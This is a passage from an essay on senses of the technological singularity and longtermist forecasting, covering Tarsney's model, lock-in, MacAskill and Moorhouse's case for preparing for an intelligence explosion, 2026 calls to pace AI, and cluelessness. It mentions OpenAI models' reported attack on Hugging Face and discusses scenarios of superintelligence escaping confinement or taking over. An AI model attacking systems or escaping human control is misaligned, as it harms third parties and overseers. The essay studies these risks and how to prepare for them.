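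Uncertainty about the risk makes long survival more likely than it would be if the risk were known to equal the average. If risks of 1% and 0.1% per century are equally probable, a state has about an 18% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries. If its risk were known to be the average, 0.55%, the chance would be only 0.4%.

The risk of collapse may also fall over time. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. If each stage carries a 10% risk of collapse, the government has about a 17% chance of lasting a million years and is bound to collapse eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance that it never collapses is about 81%. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the government therefore has to become safer from stage to stage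 as well as plan further ahead.

A violent transition followed by a long calm would affect near and distant forecasts differently. Suppose that only 10% of the effects of what people do now would survive the transition, but that each remaining effect would then have a 0.1% risk of disappearing per century. Suppose also that without a transition, the risk would be 1% per century.

| Time from now | Chance that an effect survives, with a transition | Without a transition |
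|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

With these invented numbers, the transition lowers the chance that an effect will last to any given date within about the next 25,000 years, and raises it for later dates. MacAskill suggests, as an example, that the liberalism of the American constitution might survive a transition. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built AGI-run institutions on liberal principles, the founders would have influenced the far future in a way they wanted.

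### Tarsney's model

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do now. It requires some of those effects to be both lasting and foreseeable. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) tests this view by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years by a tiny amount, p.

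To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving for a thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that time. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He considers this estimate very cautious because the first efforts to reduce a risk usually achieve more than later ones.

The model starts a thousand years from now and counts the benefit until a nullifying event occurs. This is an event after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe is one example, because it would destroy a civilisation that the research had saved. The evolution of another intelligent species is another, because there would then be a civilisation even if humans had died out. If such events happen at a rate r per year, the probability that none has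 happened by year t is e<sup>−rt</sup>, and the expected benefit is

p ∫ V(t) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt,

where V(t) is the value per year of having a civilisation. The rate r works like the risk of collapse in the tables above, since 1% per century is about 0.0001 per year.

In Tarsney's first scenario, people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and V grows roughly in proportion. Since the integral of t³e<sup>−rt</sup> from zero to infinity is 6/r⁴, a rate ten times lower can make the benefit ten thousand times larger. In the second scenario, people stay on Earth and V stays at its present level, about 6 billion healthy years per year, or 600,000 times the benefit of the health programmes. The expected benefit of the research is then about pV/r, or 0.000000012/r. The table gives the results as multiples of the benefit of the health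 programmes.

| Nullifying events per year | Approximate risk per century | People settle other stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 47 million | 0.01 |

Extinction research does more good than the health programmes if the rate is below about 0.000135 per year with settlement (a risk of about 1.3% per century), or 0.000000012 per year without it (about 0.0001% per century). A risk of 1% per century is therefore just low enough for longtermism with settlement, but about 8,000 times too high without it.

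The thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious inputs. If $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and the Solar System came to support a hundred times as much value as it does now, the second threshold would rise to about 0.006 per year, or 45% per century. He considers a rate that low entirely realistic.

Uncertainty about the inputs also strengthens the case for longtermism. Even if there is only one chance in a thousand that people settle other stars and, if they do, one in a thousand that r is as low as one in a million, the research is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But this advantage comes almost entirely from an outcome with a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, and Tarsney doubts whether people should base decisions on such tiny probabilities.

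People might fail to influence the far future because nothing they can do would last, or because they cannot tell which actions would. Tarsney's calculation does not distinguish between these two reasons, but he finds the second more plausible. He reasons that someone who knew the exact odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them.

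Tarsney and MacAskill disagree about which effects are likely to last. Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions are easier to undo than extinction, so they would have a higher r (the rate at which later events cancel an effect). MacAskill replies that AGI could make values last, and that extinction may be less final than it seems. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at around 50%.

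The long timescale weakens this second reply. A 50% chance of a new intelligent species within 500 million years is a rate of only about 1.4 in a billion per year, far below both of Tarsney's thresholds. The first reply depends on machines that do not yet exist. Before AGI, the historical record supports Tarsney, since few institutions have lasted even a thousand years.

### What each sense implies about the far future

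A singularity in the pace sense implies almost nothing about the far future. People might fall behind technology for a century and then catch up, or they might fall behind permanently under rulers whose values never change. It matters mainly because it could affect who those rulers would be. If governments cannot keep up, the lasting values may be those of whoever controls the machines.

Growth affects how much is at stake in the far future more than how predictable that future is. In Tarsney's model, growth raises V(t) but does not change r. An end to technological progress would remove one cause of upheaval, but people can still revolt in a stagnant economy.

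An intelligence explosion affects predictability more directly, but could either raise or lower it. MacAskill expects an explosion to bring technological maturity sooner and to turn a small lead into a decisive one, which would help one country or alliance form a singleton. But it could also produce many competing groups of machines, giving selection more groups to act on. Lock-in doesn't require an explosion, since Finnveden and colleagues' argument for it assumes only human-level AI.

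The strong form of the prediction sense rules out both the track hypothesis and any confidence that values will drift, because both are forecasts about the world after the threshold. The weak form is compatible with lock-in because the two concern what people at different times can predict. Finnveden and colleagues say that lock-in happens at a given time if some feature of the long-term future is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. People today could therefore be unable to foresee the year 12,000 even if people in 2200 will be able to.

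MacAskill guesses that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Since the typical size of an error varies with the square root of the variance, this would shrink the typical error in forecasts of that value by only about 18%.

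## What each meaning recommends doing beforehand

If events this century could fix some features of the future for a very long time, people have a reason to prepare for those events. The right preparation depends on which kind of singularity they expect, because the advice that goes with each meaning rests on a different premise.

### Slowing change or raising capacity

In the crossing model of the pace sense, if arrivals of technology grow by 7% a year and human capacity grows by 3%, arrivals overtake capacity after 17 years. Slowing the growth of arrivals to 6% postpones this to 23 years, and so does raising the growth of capacity to 4%. The two policies differ politically, because a country can train judges and officials on its own but gains little time by slowing its own technology if its rivals carry on. Both policies assume that human capacity will not speed up enough by itself.

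*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show how faster progress would leave less time for decisions. Suppose everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

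The danger comes from uneven acceleration, in which events speed up but human thought and conversation do not. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, the same history would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by imagining that the century passes at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think AI will probably cause a real acceleration of this size. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate. They expect mathematics to speed up more than drug development, which has to wait for trials. But progress may not keep pace with effort, and slow stages like those that held back software releases could make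 it take considerably longer than a decade.

One could object that preparation is pointless. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would take over, and one with the right goals could solve the other problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, will matter little once AI can do it far better. They give several reasons why other decisions cannot wait:

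| Why waiting fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem arrives before AI that could solve it | A group uses moderately capable AI to seize a government, and later controls the superintelligence too |
| Early rules become precedents | Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could govern much larger drone armies |
| The remedy takes years | Treaties, elections and training cannot go much faster, however good the advice |
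| People will agree only while nobody knows who will win | The United States and China promise to share power after one of them builds superintelligence |
| The people in charge may not use AI's help | Procurement and privacy rules keep officials from using the best systems |

The bargain between the United States and China is the most urgent because the winner would have no reason to make it afterwards. Beforehand, each side might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. But each would have to trust the other to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible.

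### The calls to pace AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

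A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training. He later said AI development might have to be paced to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". In 2025 he had expected people to adapt without such help. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

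In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Inspection alone would not be enough, because somebody would also have to punish companies that raced. But if every company would rather slow down together than race ahead alone, inspection might be enough, since each would only need to know that the others had slowed. Nolan reports, citing experts, that the companies want both a way to verify a slowdown and rules that bind every company at once.

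In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that month that he had proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, the one step it could take without its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

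The most common objection to a pause is that it would give China the lead. Nolan reports that some experts would respond with a treaty like those on nuclear arms, in which each side inspects the other. Inspection may be harder for AI, because inspectors would have to find out what a data centre is computing rather than count missiles.

Improve the News, a site that summarises opposing opinions, gives three further objections: that existing AI systems have disproved the case for a pause, that defences against misuse require hands-on experience, and that nobody should regulate what does not yet exist. The second is the strongest, since a complete halt to research would also stop researchers from learning about defence. It is weaker against slower progress, which would give them more time with each generation of systems. The first is hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face, and the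 third would rule out almost any preparation for a fast transition.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. This shows that a company can hold back a product, but such a delay does not slow the most advanced AI development if competitors keep going. The signatories also need help from a government whose president had vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported that month.

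### Planning around dates and trends

Someone who expects a singularity in the growth sense can plan around projected dates. This assumes that past trends are regular enough for those dates to be roughly right.

Suppose a charity has $1 million to prepare institutions for explosive growth. The work takes ten years and is useless unless finished in time, and savings earn 5% a year. If the charity knew that growth would take off in exactly 20 years, it should save for ten years and then spend $1.63 million. Starting five years sooner would reduce the budget by 22%. But if it saved for ten years and growth took off after 12, it would have done only a fifth of the work. The charity should start well before its best guess requires, because starting too late can make nearly all its spending useless, while starting too early only loses some interest.

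If the date is less certain, the choice depends on how the yearly chance of takeoff compares with the interest rate. Suppose work done at any time before takeoff is useful, and the chance of takeoff is a constant h per year. If the charity saves for s years at an interest rate r, its money grows by a factor of e<sup>rs</sup>, but the chance that it can still use the money in time falls to e<sup>−hs</sup>, so saving is better only if r is greater than h. At 5% interest, the charity should spend now if it thinks takeoff is more likely than not within about 14 years, and save if it expects a longer wait. A revision as large as the two-decade shift in Metaculus's date for general AI could easily reverse the advice.

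People who want resources after the takeoff have another reason to save. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if machines do most of the work, most income will go to owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it.

A small error in the growth rate has a large effect over long periods. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year instead of about 3% from 1950 to 2020, it would have been about 36% of its actual size in 2020. (That is nearly twice the size of Germany's economy, not roughly equal to it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say.) An error in the exponent φ, which measures how strongly existing output helps to produce more, can be worse because it is harder to notice. The table applies the equation X' = aX<sup>φ</sup> to an economy that initially grows by 3% a year.

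| φ | Growth rate after 20 years | Years until output is 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 332 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 230 |
| 1.1 | 3.2% | 166 |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 65 |

Ordinary booms and recessions change growth by more than 0.2 percentage points, so 20 years of data would barely distinguish an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1, even though the dates implied by those two exponents are 166 years apart.

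The exponent also affects how much it matters to be first. Suppose two countries follow the same growth curve and one is a fixed time ahead. Under exponential growth, the leader stays larger by the same factor. In a faster-than-exponential example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the leader is 20 times as large as the follower at one point and about 150 times as large one unit of time later. A government that expected exponential growth could reasonably let a rival go first, but this would be a serious mistake if growth were faster than exponential.

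### Acting before the loop starts

If the singularity is an intelligence explosion, people should work on its initial conditions, because they may be unable to correct the process once it is running. Vinge gave two reasons for this in 1993. He expected a machine that thinks a million times as fast as its keepers to escape any confinement, since it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. He also thought that rules strict enough to control such a machine would make it less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. The second reason is less convincing, because people also compete to sell products that customers can trust, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect users to prefer honest and reliable AI.

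Vinge believed that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thought people could set the initial conditions, though they might not know which actions were the right ones.

The comparison with an avalanche is only partly encouraging, because if tiny differences decide the outcome, as at Maxwell's singular points, nobody can tell which small action will help. People are more likely to choose well if the outcome depends on large differences, such as the first system's goals and who controls it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance how an AI should respond to a president's order that may conflict with the constitution.

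In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. People who need a month to find and correct a fault could do so 60 times during a five-year takeoff, but not even once in 100 hours. In his 2005 notes, Vinge warned that a hard takeoff might come with no more warning than an earthquake and could be beyond any rational planning. His worst case, from 1998, is an arms race in which two countries spy on each other's superintelligence programmes and take enormous risks in the final hours. The explosion sense therefore gives even a country that expects to win a reason to support agreements against such races.

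MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to slow the explosion. A country with a large lead could use it to proceed more carefully, or governments could require safety tests before release. They also suggest starting the explosion sooner, because if researchers make the easy software improvements now, fewer will remain when machines take over the research, and the fastest phase may be slower. This would help only if the number of possible improvements is limited, and if the slower peak gives people more time than they lose by starting earlier.

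### Whether an unknowable future leaves anything to do

Bostrom objected in 1998 that strong unpredictability would leave people no reason to choose one way of creating superintelligence over another, because they could not expect it to lead to a better world.

This argument is sound, but it leaves some choices open. People could still care about what happens before the threshold and decide whether to cross it. Someone who prefers known dangers to unknown ones might want to delay. But someone who dislikes the present world would be just as justified in hurrying, because neither would know anything about what lies beyond.

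Sandberg complained that saying "we cannot predict anything" ends inquiry, as "it is the will of God" does, and makes people feel helpless. Hanson agreed. He thought the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that with a soft takeoff "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

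A claim can be discouraging and still true, so the complaint does not refute strong unpredictability. It does show that wrongly thinking the future is unknowable is much more harmful than wrongly thinking we can know something about it, because people give up forecasts that might have saved them instead of just wasting some effort.

### Cluelessness and the replies to it

Philosophers have raised a similar problem that does not depend on superhuman minds. In a 2000 article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Even trivial acts can change who meets whom and which children are born, so their effects may spread for thousands of years. People can foresee only a tiny part of these effects. Lenman concludes that people cannot judge acts by their overall consequences.

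Hilary Greaves replied in her 2016 article *Cluelessness* that this worry is often harmless. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. The unknown effects therefore cancel out in expectation. She considers complex cluelessness much more serious. In these cases, people have real reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects and cannot tell how to weigh them. Slowing AI is plausibly such a case, since it could give institutions time to prepare but could also hand the lead to a less careful developer.

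One reply is to calculate expected value with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a policy does 10 units of good if it works and 5 units of harm if it backfires. If p is the probability that it works, its expected value is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive if p is above one third. A cautious rule is to adopt the policy only if its expected value is positive for every probability in the range.

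| What the forecaster can say about p | Expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.4 and 0.7 | 1 to 5.5 | adopt |
| Between 0.2 and 0.7 | −2 to 5.5 | undecided |
| Nothing | −5 to 10 | undecided |

Under weak unpredictability, the ranges are wide, but some still support a decision. Every policy whose effects lie beyond the threshold falls in the last row under strong unpredictability.

A second reply is to choose robust actions, which do reasonably well across many possible futures. In 1998 Mitchell Porter, one of Hanson's commentators, suggested listing the assumptions on which scenarios differ and tabulating every combination. Vinge liked the idea, though he noted that planners often do well with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that improve decisions in general, such as training officials to use AI and building systems that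 check arguments. Even these measures don't do well in every scenario, because better strategic advice also helps people who want to seize power. If strong unpredictability is true, an action that does well in every listed scenario may still do badly in the real future, and nobody can say how likely that is.

A third reply is to keep options open and postpone irreversible choices. This makes sense if people will know more later and will still be able to act on what they know. Under weak unpredictability, both conditions are plausible, since the prediction horizon moves forward as time passes. Under strong unpredictability, people can't learn anything about what lies beyond the threshold until they have crossed it. People who live afterwards might know much more, but nobody today could have any reason to think that such people will exist, or that they will use those options well.

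### Whether to write a constitution for space now

Governments could try to decide now who may claim asteroids, planets and other stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a major new agreement is likely by around 2027, mainly because senior international officials have told them so. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that took over the Solar System's resources could outgrow all others without fighting anyone. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first claims could last indefinitely.

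In the pace sense, the main concern is that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments should start talks now, keep the text short, and create a body that can revise the rules quickly.

In the growth sense, the deadline for preparing depends on the growth rate. A space economy 0.01% as large as Earth's would reach 1% in about 46 years if it grew 10 percentage points a year faster than Earth's economy, and in about 15 years if it grew 30 points faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, so governments would not have to predict the date.

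The explosion sense favours firm commitments before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first. Afterwards the leader could simply take what it wanted.

Weak unpredictability favours a temporary rule, such as a ban on missions beyond the Solar System without wide international consent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a good constitution is worth 100 and a bad one −100. If today's drafters have an even chance of getting it right, the expected value of fixing it now is zero. A temporary ban costs 10 in delayed settlement but lets later drafters get it right 80% of the time, so it is worth 60 − 10 = 50. If the ban has a probability f of failing, and someone then seizes everything at a loss of 100, its value is

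60(1 − f) − 100f − 10 = 50 − 160f.

The ban is therefore better than drafting a constitution now if the ban's chance of failing is below about 31%. Under strong unpredictability, nobody could estimate that chance or say whether later drafters would do better than a coin toss.

| Sense | Advice on a space constitution | Premise that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Start negotiating now and make the rules easy to revise | Diplomacy cannot speed up as much as technology |
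| Growth | Set a trigger, such as 1% of Earth's economy | The trend gives enough warning |
| Explosion | Bind every country before one pulls ahead | Nobody can overrule the leader afterwards |
| Prediction, weak | Ban irreversible steps for now and decide the rest later | Later drafters will know more and still have a choice |
| Prediction, strong | None, if the effects fall beyond the threshold | No useful knowledge of those effects is possible |

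The explosion sense favours permanent commitments, while weak unpredictability favours temporary ones. A treaty could combine them by fixing who must agree to a settlement and leaving the terms open, but even that requires some foresight. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if digital minds can vote and each copy counts, whoever copies itself fastest would gain the most power. A clause allowing later governments to redefine who may vote would reduce this danger, but today's drafters would still have to decide who could use it.
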